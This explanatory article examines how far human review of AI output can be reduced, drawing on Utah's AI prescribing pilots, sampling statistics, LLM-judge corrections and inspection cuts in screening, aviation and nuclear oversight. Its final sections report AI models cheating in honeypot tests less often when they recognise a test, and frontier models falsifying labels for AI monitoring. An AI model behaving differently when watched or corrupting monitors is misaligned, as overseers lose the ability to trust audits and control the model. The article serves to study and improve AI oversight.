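To advance, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system must not miss any hard stops, which are fixed rules that make the system refuse a case or pass it to a person, for example when the patient is under 18, is pregnant, or has severe acne. Missing a benchmark stops the advance rather than delaying it. The office says pilots move out of supervision based on evidence rather than a schedule.

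Nolla must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and returns every case to physician review. The state can also end the agreement at any time, and independent auditors examine the decision logs and stress-test the safeguards.

Dodge's plan would react to errors sooner than Utah's arrangement with Nolla. A single defect in the sample would restore full checking, whereas a disagreement between a physician and Nolla's system leads only to a review of that case. The Utah office's published triggers for full review do not include a fall in the rate at which physicians agree with the system, though the office's contract with Nolla may set further conditions. The lack of such a trigger would matter because a wrongly chosen acne cream seldom causes a severe adverse event. If physicians reviewed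 a 10% sample and recognised every error in it, the system would make ten wrong prescriptions on average by the time they found one. If they recognised half the errors in the sample, it would make 20.

The agreement target is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Physicians approve a prescription that the AI system has already proposed, so some of their agreement may be automation bias. Using two physicians helps, but both see the same proposal and may make the same mistake. Agreement rates are easier to interpret when compared with how often physicians agree among themselves. The State of Utah reported this comparison in early data from a separate pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Clinicians agreed with the system as often as with each other. The disagreements generally involved mild risks, and the system tended to be too cautious. These results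 favour lighter review, though two clinicians can agree and both be wrong.

Utah has tightened one of its rules for Doctronic. In the pilot's first phase, a physician reviews every refill beforehand. This phase was originally due to end after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, a long record with common drugs could have reduced the checks on a drug the system had rarely renewed.

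Several features of Nolla's pilot suit a staged reduction: the AI system can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments from an approved list, errors are usually reversible, and patients can contact a physician at any time. But the Utah Office of AI Policy acknowledges that the state's Medical Board has raised concerns about the supervision of its prescribing pilots.

### How much a clean record proves

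The number of checks in a clean record limits what it can establish. If an AI system makes serious errors at a rate p, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a control, and finds no failures in 60 items, may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. The rule of three gives the same 5% limit (3 ÷ 60).

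If reviewers recognise only a share h of errors, a check comes back clean more often than it should. The chance that any one check reveals an error is hp instead of p, so the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (nh)

Here is the highest plausible error rate after a run of checks in which reviewers found nothing:

| Clean checks | Reviewers recognise every error | Reviewers recognise half | Reviewers recognise 14% |
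|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 21% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.07% |

Nolla's first stage covers 100 patients. If none of them has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If none of 500 patients had one, that upper limit would fall to 0.6%. This may be enough evidence for an acne cream, but it would be far too little for a drug that can kill.

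The same calculation is a problem for the maturity reading, because as an AI system improves, people need to check more outputs to prove the improvement directly. An organisation needs about 3,000 clean checks to show that serious errors occur in fewer than one output in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that they occur in fewer than one in 10,000. At three minutes each, 30,000 checks take 1,500 hours. If reviewers find one error, the limit rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so a team needs over 50% more checks for the same assurance.

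The number of checks needed hardly depends on how much the system produces. The PCAOB notes that population size has almost no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. If a system produces 300,000 outputs a year, 30,000 checks cover 10% of them. If output grows to three million, the same 30,000 checks cover only 1% but support the same conclusion about the error rate. Cutting the number of checks by nine tenths, however, makes the lowest error rate that the organisation can demonstrate ten times higher.

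Random sampling at low coverage can measure the error rate, but it stops few errors. If reviewers check 1% of outputs, they can correct at most 1% of the wrong ones, and the rest take effect unless something else stops them. Sampling can show that automated checks and a good system are working, but it cannot replace them.

The checked outputs also have to be a random sample of current work. If reviewers check a thousand drafts that they picked because they looked easy, and find no errors, they learn little about the other drafts. Checks on last year's model are evidence about this year's only to the extent that the two behave alike, which is hard to know without new checks.

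### Making a few human labels go further

AI systems can reduce the amount of human checking needed to estimate an error rate. An AI judge, meaning a language model that assesses another model's output, can label thousands of outputs cheaply, but it makes mistakes. A method called prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's total:

estimated error rate = share the judge flags in the large set + (share people find wrong − share the judge flags) in the small set

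Suppose the judge labels 10,000 outputs and flags 12% as wrong. People and the judge both label another 400, chosen at random. The people find 40 errors, or 10%. The judge flags 44 outputs, or 11%, because it misses four errors and raises eight false alarms. It flags one percentage point too many, so the corrected estimate of the error rate is 12% − 1% = 11%.

Adding the judge's labels makes the estimate more precise. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in the estimate, is 1.5 percentage points with the 400 human labels alone and about 0.9 with the judge's labels added. Without the judge, the team would need to label about 1,050 outputs by hand to get the same precision. The human labels are now needed only to measure how the judge differs from people, and the two agree on 388 of the 400 outputs. The method corrects for the judge's bias even if nobody knows its cause,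 provided the 400 outputs are representative and their human labels are correct.

A poor judge saves much less work. Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting its labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and a judge misjudges 10% of all the answers. Even if the judge catches every real error, it raises as many false alarms, so half of its flags are wrong. With unlimited labels from this judge, people would still have to provide about 56% of the labels they would need without it. The saving gets closer to half as the model's errors become rarer.

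The limit assumes that each output is simply right or wrong, that the human labels are true, and that people label a random sample. Whether it applies also depends on how accurate the judge is on the particular task. A judge that can run a program or consult a reference answer may be far more reliable than the model that produced the output. If so, the limit does not apply. In the example with 400 labels, the judge was wrong 3% of the time and the model 10%, so the number of human labels needed could fall by more than half. The theorem is most restrictive for the newest and most capable models, because an organisation may have no better model to judge them.

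Recent work makes the judge's errors explicit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, ask how an organisation can certify that a model's failure rate is below a chosen level when its judge is imperfect. They first use a small human-labelled set to estimate the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate. They then convert the required failure rate, α, into the share of outputs that such a judge would flag at that rate:

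flagged share at the limit = false-alarm rate + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × α

Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%, and the judge catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. A model exactly at the limit would have 10% + 70% × 5% = 13.5% of its outputs flagged. To pass, a model's flag rate must be below that by a safety margin, because the small human-labelled set gives only rough estimates of the judge's two error rates. Without the margin, an organisation could certify an unsafe model because it overestimated the judge's false-alarm rate.

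The margin can be large. With 400 human labels and 10,000 from the judge, Feng and colleagues' formula lets a model pass if the judge flags no more than about 10.9% of its outputs. Since the judge flags 10% of correct outputs, the model would need a true failure rate of about 1.3% or lower to pass. If people tested the model on the 400 human-labelled outputs alone, it could pass with a failure rate of about 3.2%, so the judge makes certification harder here. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 1%, a model with a true failure rate of about 3.6% could pass, and the judge would help slightly. For rare errors, the organisation therefore needs a judge with very few false alarms.

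Feng and colleagues prove more generally that using the judge improves on a test with human labels alone only when the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate are good enough. Experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers supported the theory. Their test is less likely than versions of prediction-powered inference to certify a model that deserves it, but it can be used to identify the judge's faults, which helps an organisation choose a better one. All the practical methods did worse than a hypothetical test given the judge's exact error rates, so a shortage of human labels still limited their performance even with 10,000 judge labels.

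Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to estimate a model's failure rate more accurately using a small human-labelled set. They estimate it together with the judge's two error rates, which they restrict to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This prevents a few unusual labels from producing an absurd estimate. The restriction can introduce some bias, which they accept to reduce random error. The mean squared error, which combines both, was up to about 9% lower than with methods that treat all outputs alike.

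Dividing outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating its error rates separately in each group produced larger gains. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method, and it helped most when human labels were scarcest. A judge may be reliable on routine outputs but poor on unusual ones, which a single average would hide.

None of these methods can correct mistakes in the human labels. If the people who label the small set recognise only half of the errors, prediction-powered inference will adjust thousands of AI labels to match theirs and produce an estimate of about half the true error rate. Adding more AI labels makes that wrong estimate look more precise. An organisation that keeps only a few human checks therefore needs reviewers with enough time and expertise to label correctly.

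## What happened when other industries cut human inspection?

In a Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists did 44% less reading with AI support, and screening found more cancers. Boeing removed thousands of quality checks from its assembly lines and says it later reinstated them, after its union and the US aviation regulator objected. The US nuclear regulator has approved a 38% cut in routine inspection hours, but it is too early to know how that will affect safety.

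| | Breast screening | Boeing | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut | The second radiologist, for most mammograms | Inspectors' checks on mechanics' finished work | 38% of routine inspection hours |
| Evidence beforehand | A study of old mammograms, then a randomised trial | The company's own defect counts, which inspectors disputed | 25 years of improving safety figures under fuller inspection |
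| Who measures the outcome | Researchers, who counted cancers that came to light later | Mostly Boeing, until complaints brought in the regulator | The regulator that made the cut |
| Way back | Easy while there are enough radiologists | Took years, while experienced staff were leaving | Allowed, but with no fixed trigger |

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether one would usually be enough if an AI system sorted the images first. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1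 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Radiologists could also use the system's output when judging an image.

A 44% cut in workload means that mammograms got about 1.1 readings on average instead of two, so roughly one in eight still had two readers. A radiologist still looked at every image.

Before the trial, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) tested an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women whose cancers were found between screenings, checking whether it located the tumours correctly. A study of old images cannot show how radiologists behave once they know the AI's score, which is one reason to run a trial.

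The researchers first checked that the new arrangement was safe. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for the first 80,033 women: 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the aim at that stage was to show that detection had not fallen. The later results, from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and HealthDay (2026), were better:

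| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate, if every interval cancer counts as a miss | about 80% | about 74% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) made them the main outcome of the trial. They matter because a radiologist who overlooks a tumour records a normal mammogram and has no reason to doubt it, so researchers need the later diagnosis as ground truth.

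It is an imperfect measure, since some tumours are too small to see at screening or have not yet formed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in the other 69%.

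The numbers of interval cancers are also small. The rates correspond to about 82 with AI support and 93 without, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13. The 12% reduction is therefore not statistically significant, though the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse. If the Swiss proportion held in Sweden, only about 29 of the 93 cancers in the double-reading group were visible at screening. A reading method that missed 50% more of these visible cancers would have added only about 14 interval cancers, so the interval-cancer count alone might not have revealed a moderate loss of skill, although the higher detection rate makes such a loss unlikely.

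Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, so detecting more is not always a benefit. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. But *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. ecancer reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years.

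MASAI is good evidence of efficient oversight, but it does not show that one radiologist would do as well without the AI system, or that the system could read mammograms alone.

Going back to two readers would have been simple during the trial, when half the women still had them. It may be harder for a screening programme that adopts AI because it has too few radiologists, and the researchers thought the case for AI was strongest in such programmes. It would be harder still if the radiologists were out of practice.

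### Quality inspection at Boeing

At Boeing, an inspector traditionally signs off each job after a mechanic finishes it. In January 2019, *Boeing revamps quality control* (Gates, 2019) reported that the company planned to remove about 450 inspector positions that year and perhaps as many again in 2020. It had just over 3,000 inspectors in the Seattle area. Mechanics would verify more of their own work, and for some jobs inspectors would check one part in 100 or one in 1,000. *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union* (Tully, 2024) reports the machinists' union's claim that Boeing removed 3,200 of the 14,300 inspections on each 737 MAX, or 22%, between 2017 and 2019. That figure comes from the union, which had jobs to protect.

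Boeing had a reasonable case for some of its inspection cuts. On the 787, mechanics used to measure the gaps between wing and fuselage by trial and error and write the results in a ledger. A new electronic probe measured and recorded each gap automatically. Inspectors kept checking every aircraft until Boeing's data showed few defects, then checked only periodically. Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, the vice president who led the plan, also argued that mechanics had come to depend on a second person to find their mistakes.

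Gonzalez-Beltran also noted that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective", but this is a weaker argument for removing them than it sounds. Suppose mechanics leave 100 defects and inspectors catch 87, so that 13 escape. Without the inspectors, mechanics would have to leave 87% fewer defects to match that result. According to Boeing's internal figures, defects per aircraft fell 20% between 2017 and 2018. An average fall of that size could not justify removing an inspection that caught 87% of defects, although the improvement may have been much larger on the particular jobs where Boeing dropped inspections, and later checks would catch some of the remaining defects.

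The defect counts were also in doubt. Inspectors told their union that managers pressed them to have faults fixed without recording them. One inspector told Gates that the defect "has not gone away" but had "just stopped being documented". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, had confirmed in December 2018 that employees reworked some wiring after its final inspection without recording the work. Gonzalez-Beltran called these cases isolated. If they were not, weaker recording caused part of the fall in recorded defects that Boeing was using to justify fewer inspections.

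Boeing had one safeguard that worked. Its auditors watched a random sample of jobs in some categories, and a poor result brought back full inspection, much as in Dodge's sampling plan. At the end of 2018 they watched 1,200 of 60,000 electrical grounding jobs, which protect aircraft components from lightning and static electricity. Gates reported in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* that mechanics did 93% correctly, short of the required 95%. Inspectors then had to check these jobs until ten aircraft in a row met the standard.

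A shortfall that large in a sample of 1,200 is unlikely to be due to chance. It implies about 4,200 faulty jobs in three months, before later checks on the line. The true number may have been higher, since mechanics probably take more care when an auditor is watching.

The wider reversal took longer. In April 2019 Boeing agreed to let a union committee review the removed inspections, and in 2019 and 2020 it restored inspections of some precisely drilled holes. The union then complained to the FAA about ten cases. In May 2021 the FAA found that Boeing had broken its rules in all ten, sometimes by giving inspection authority to production staff without the right training or certification. The FAA was ruling on compliance, so we can't infer from its finding how many more defects had escaped.

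Accounts of the job cuts conflict. *Congress demands records from Boeing to investigate lapses in production quality* (Gates, 2021) reported that Boeing had cut hundreds of inspector jobs. The IAM, the machinists' union, says the company recalled laid-off inspectors. Boeing said at the time that overall quality staffing had not fallen. In January 2024, it told Gates that it had never eliminated the 900 positions and had reinstated every check it removed under the plan (*Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*, 2024).

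From 2020, Boeing found gaps in 787 fuselages that almost stopped deliveries for nearly two years. The plan had ended most in-person inspection of shimming, the work of filling such gaps, so a connection is plausible, but neither Gates nor Tully shows that the old inspections would have caught these faults. Boeing also lost about 6,000 union members between 2019 and 2021, many of them experienced machinists who took retirement packages during the pandemic. Tully quotes a company spokesperson who said the loss of institutional knowledge was "especially acute in quality compliance". Boeing could not replace that experience as quickly as it could reinstate an inspection by changing a procedure.

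### The door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at 16,000 feet. The four bolts meant to secure it were missing. Boeing's head of quality said workers had opened the plug at the factory without the correct paperwork, and that the crew who closed it were not responsible for refitting the hardware. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, told Congress that Boeing had no record of the work. Tully found no evidence that inspectors knew about the work or checked it.

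The FAA then audited the factory for six weeks and found failures in 33 of the 89 aspects of production it reviewed, as Fortune (2024) reported. The agency called the problems with Boeing's quality system unacceptable and capped 737 MAX production, according to testimony published by the US Department of Transportation. Later that year, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) still had questions about whether the people inspecting Boeing's work were qualified and independent.

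These findings establish that the bolts and the paperwork were missing and that Boeing's quality system had serious faults in 2024. The claim that the 2019 plan caused the accident is an inference. Boeing says it had restored the inspections by then, and a single audit cannot show whether quality had declined since 2019. The missing paperwork also suggests a different explanation. If inspectors learn of a job through its paperwork, nobody would have asked them to check the plug, however many inspectors Boeing employed. The plan and the loss of experienced staff could still have weakened the habit of following procedures, but that is difficult to test.

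### Inspection hours at US nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a minimum programme of inspections for every US nuclear power plant. In 2019 its staff had already suggested changing the sample sizes for some of them, as Power Technology reported. In February 2026, in NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), they proposed much deeper cuts:

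| Area | Current hours per site each year | Proposed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Finding and fixing problems, follow-up of events, and checks on performance data | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Two resident inspectors would remain at each plant and take over some work from visiting specialists. The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March, with changes set out in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They kept a team inspection of how well each plant finds and corrects its own problems, but made it smaller and less frequent. They also ordered a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years, instead of the yearly one the staff had proposed. That averages about 58 hours a year, down from 280.

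The lower minimum applies to every plant, whatever its own record, although poor results still bring extra inspections. The staff justified it with trends across the whole industry:

- Accident precursors, which are events or equipment faults that raise the risk of a serious accident, fell by about 60% over 25 years.
- Since 2020, reactors have had about half as many sudden shutdowns per year as in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
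- Inspection findings above the lowest level of significance have averaged about 70% fewer per year since 2015 than in 2000–2014.
- Performance indicators outside the normal range were 86% less common in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.

Shutdowns are good evidence because they happen whether or not an inspector is present. Inspection findings are weaker evidence, since fewer inspections or a higher threshold would also reduce them. The NRC staff gave less weight to findings of very low significance, whose number had changed with inspectors' interpretation of the rules. They also noted that revised security thresholds explained part of the fall in more serious findings.

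Even the best of these figures describe plants that received roughly 2,000 hours of inspection a year, so they cannot show how the same plants would perform with 1,245. An earlier, smaller cut provides some evidence. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* points out that hours peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012, so they had already fallen by about 16%. Crowell raises this because the staff paper implied that hours had been steady, but it also helps the supporters' case, since the main safety figures stayed good as hours fell. However, the new total is about half the peak, a much larger cut.

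Supporters argue that inspectors should spend less time where they rarely find problems. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* says nuclear plants have become safer, partly because of equipment they added after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and that oversight can shrink without compromising safety. Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency* reports that Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, described the plants' security, radiation and emergency programmes as "fairly mature".

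Critics reply that the inspections may partly explain the good record. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, warned of political influence on the regulator and pointed to the self-inspections that overlooked problems at Fukushima. The cuts followed a law and a presidential order directing the agency to reduce the burden on industry, so safety data were not the only reason. The staff's own list of disadvantages includes missing hidden design faults and noticing a decline later.

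Crowell voted for the plan but opposed making engineering inspections less than annual before a thorough review of the new programme. The other changes will also make the programme's effects harder to measure. Inspectors will now document a problem only if it has had an actual impact, so recorded findings should fall even if plants perform as before. The commissioners also suspended a planned review of the previous engineering inspections and ordered a review of the new version two years after it begins. In September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to the NRC's chairman, questioning whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effects of its reforms.

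The NRC is also giving up control of one of its most direct tests, the force-on-force exercise, in which a mock attack shows whether a plant's guards can stop intruders. Like a seeded fault, the exercise reveals weaknesses that ordinary records may not. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plants will run these exercises themselves by 2028 while the NRC observes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects to the loss of independent testing. A plant that helps design its own test has an incentive to make it easier.

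The commissioners said they could readjust inspections after "a significant decline in safety performance", but did not define what would count as one. Crowell asked for specific warning signs by the end of 2026. Restoring the inspection hours would require inspectors, and the NRC plans to train some of its regional staff for licensing work. Crowell doubts that people can move between inspection and licensing after a short course.

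### What carries over to AI

An organisation could test lighter review of AI output the way MASAI tested single reading. The insurance team could randomly assign drafts to its old and new review procedures, then compare appeals and corrections over several months. The team would need many drafts if serious errors are rare. MASAI enrolled over 100,000 women and recorded about 175 interval cancers.

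Boeing's experience shows the danger of trusting a fall in recorded errors and the limits of measuring coverage from records. If an AI agent changes a file outside the logged work, reviewers could inspect every logged change and still miss it. The lesson from the nuclear case is that an organisation should set its rules for restoring full review before it reassigns the reviewers.

Evidence about an AI system goes out of date faster than evidence about a factory process or a reactor. MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its final results, and it used version 1.7 of its AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers,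 which screening tends to miss. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists would therefore read the mammograms for more of the cancers found at screening, but for about the same share of interval cancers. A new version of a language model can change its behaviour across far more kinds of work, so an old trial would be weaker evidence about it.

More importantly, many AI errors never come to light, whereas an undetected tumour usually grows until a doctor finds it. A customer may appeal if an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, but has little reason to complain about being overpaid. A mistaken summary may lead a manager to make a poor decision that nobody traces back to the summary. If an organisation waited for such errors to surface, almost any reduction in review would look safe. It has to create its own ground truth by having experts re-examine a random sample in depth or by planting known errors.

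## What does automated auditing take over from people?

Experts need a lot of time to establish ground truth, so organisations increasingly give parts of the work to software. Doing so reduces assurance least in machine-checked proof, where a small program can reject any faulty proof, however long. In financial audits and audits of AI models, software covers far more material than people could, but someone still has to decide whether its findings are right and what they mean.

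An audit has five steps, and software has taken over different amounts of each:

| Step | Financial audit | Behavioural audit of an AI model | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to test | Auditors, with software that ranks transactions by risk | People name the concerns, and a model can write the scenarios | People choose the property, and software can translate it into formal language |
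| Gather evidence | Software reads the whole ledger | A model holds the test conversations | An AI system writes the proof |
| Judge the evidence | Software flags unusual entries | A model scores each conversation | A proof checker accepts or rejects the proof |
| Follow up exceptions | Auditors | People, with AI help | The AI system repairs the proof or the program |
| Sign | The auditor | The developer | Whoever publishes the claim |

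### Whole ledgers instead of samples

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the United Kingdom. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes machine-learning tools that analyse all of a company's journal entries or revenue transactions and pick out the unusual or risky ones. Auditors used to test only a sample of these records.

Suppose a company's books contain 100,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong. A random sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including at least one of them. Now suppose software checks every entry and flags 80 of the wrong ones, along with 1% of the correct ones, or 999. Auditors then have 1,079 flags to look into, of which only about one in 13 is a real error. At 15 minutes each, this takes 270 hours, compared with 15 hours for the sample.

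Testing everything can therefore create more human work than it saves. The auditors could make the tool less sensitive, but it would then flag fewer real errors. A firm short of time could keep lowering the sensitivity until its staff could handle the flags, and its files would still show 100% coverage.

Checking every transaction also does little to expose false records. Suppose a manager invents a sale and forges an invoice and a delivery note for it. Software that compares the ledger with these documents will find that they match, whether it checks 60 sales or all of them. An auditor could expose the fraud by asking the supposed customer or looking for the payment in the bank's own records, because the manager doesn't control that evidence. Software may flag an invented sale if its timing or amount is odd, but a careful forger can imitate real sales.

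The data that go into a tool therefore need a separate check. The six firms that the FRC reviewed (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) all test whether a tool gives reliable results for the data it receives. They leave each audit team to check that those data are complete and accurate, but some of their certification documents did not state this explicitly. Only two firms listed a tool's limitations in those documents, while others put them in training and guidance.

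### Do the tools improve audits?

None of the six firms formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more common tools, usually for licensing. One firm reported usage against targets, which encourages staff to use a tool whether or not it finds more errors.

The FRC understood that the firms were looking to develop this monitoring, and that their investigations into the causes of audit problems sometimes covered the use of tools. These investigations can show whether a tool contributed to a known failure, but they are less useful for finding misstatements that nobody has noticed.

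The firms supplied their evidence in the second quarter of 2024, so their practice may have improved since. They also planned to change their certification procedures to address AI's particular risks. But as of September 2026, the regulator had not published a follow-up to the 2025 review or any newer review in FRC's *Audit Thematic Reviews*. The guidance on AI that FRC (2025) published alongside the review introduced no new requirements.

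Despite the lack of monitoring, the tools may well have made audits better, since a tool that reads every entry can find things that a sample misses. But the FRC had asked whether technology improves audit quality in a 2020 review, and five years later the largest firms still had no systematic way to answer. A firm that used the tools to justify fewer hours of human testing could not show from usage figures that it still caught as many misstatements.

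### How one AI model audits another

AI developers audit their models before release. They want to know, for example, whether a model flatters its users, hides its mistakes or pursues a goal that nobody intended. In an automated behavioural audit, other models do most of this work:

1. A person describes a behaviour of concern, such as hiding a mistake.
2. A model turns the description into scenarios. In one of them, the model under test has deleted a customer's file and must report on its day's work.
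3. An auditor model plays out the scenario. It writes the customer's messages and the simulated results of any actions the tested model takes, and it can change its approach as the conversation develops.
4. A judge model reads the transcript, which is the full record of the conversation, and scores it against written criteria.
5. People read some of the transcripts, such as those with the most worrying scores, and decide what to do about them.

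Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, gives two reasons for automating audits. Human audits take a lot of researchers' time, and it is hard to know whether an audit has found everything. To get ground truth, the researchers used models that they or their colleagues had trained to misbehave in known ways, and tested whether three AI agents could find the problems:

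| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find a model's hidden goal by talking to it, searching its training data and examining its internal workings | Succeeded in 13% of attempts alone, and 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named | Distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs |
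| Red-teaming agent | Look for any worrying behaviour in hundreds of conversations | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The agent that had been told what to look for scored best. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the result suggests that people still contribute a good deal when they choose what to test. The investigator often stuck with an early idea when it should have dropped it. If its attempts had been independent and someone could always recognise the right answer, four would have been enough to reach 43%. So if Anthropic pooled many more than four, either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling step discarded some correct answers.

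The red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but with so few tests, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 93%. A person also had to review the many potentially worrying transcripts it produced, so the result partly depends on that person's judgement. Anthropic adds that planted behaviours may not resemble the faults of real models, and that it developed the investigator on the same hidden-goal problem it used for testing.

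Later tools have made these audits easier to run and measure. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, Petri (October 2025) is an open-source framework in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Bloom (December 2025) generates tests for whatever trait a researcher chooses. It needs no ground-truth labels, but without them researchers cannot measure a test's hit rate. AuditBench (March 2026) helps by providing 56 models that have hidden behaviours. If an auditor found 70% of them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, compared with 28 for a set of ten.

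### What people still read and decide

Automated auditing can save people a great deal of reading. Suppose an audit produces 10,000 transcripts that take ten minutes each to read. Reading them all would take almost 1,700 hours. If the judge flags 200 and people read only those, they need 33 hours. This shows them how many flags are false alarms, but not what the judge missed. If they spend another 50 hours reading 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find no problems, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or 98 of them, could still have problems by the rule of three.

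When developers release a new model, they publish a system card that describes their tests. The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an audit in which AI does much of the reading and scoring. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains one part of this audit. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviews each transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. Anthropic publishes the share of transcripts that score 6 or more. Outsiders can't tell from that share how many transcripts a person read or how often the person disagreed with the judge, and they would need both numbers to know how far people had checked the result.

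The company still makes the final assessment of risk, and it considers more than audit scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The company had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". No scoring rule can determine how much a few incidents should count against many good test results. AI also contributes to this assessment, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's conclusions about misalignment risk.

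A judge model can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. It may share the blind spots of the model it judges, and case studies Anthropic published in July 2026 include frontier models falsifying labels for AI monitoring.

### When a model recognises the test

A behavioural audit is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the instructions of a honeypot, a test environment that gives a model an obvious opportunity to cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

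If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit underestimates how often it will misbehave in use:

rate in the audit = r × rate when it recognises a test + (1 − r) × rate when it does not

Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% when it does not. If it recognises half of its tests, the audit will measure a cheating rate of 20.5%. If the next version recognises 90%, the measured rate will be 9.7%. The developer might conclude that cheating had halved, although both versions would cheat in 34% of cases in real use. The rate in real use could be even higher, because a model may suspect a test even when no line announces it.

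Neither human nor automated auditors can remove this bias by reading more transcripts or reading them more closely, because every transcript records behaviour in a test. One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic added realism measures to Petri in January 2026, and in March it studied how easily audits can be told apart from real use and whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments helps.

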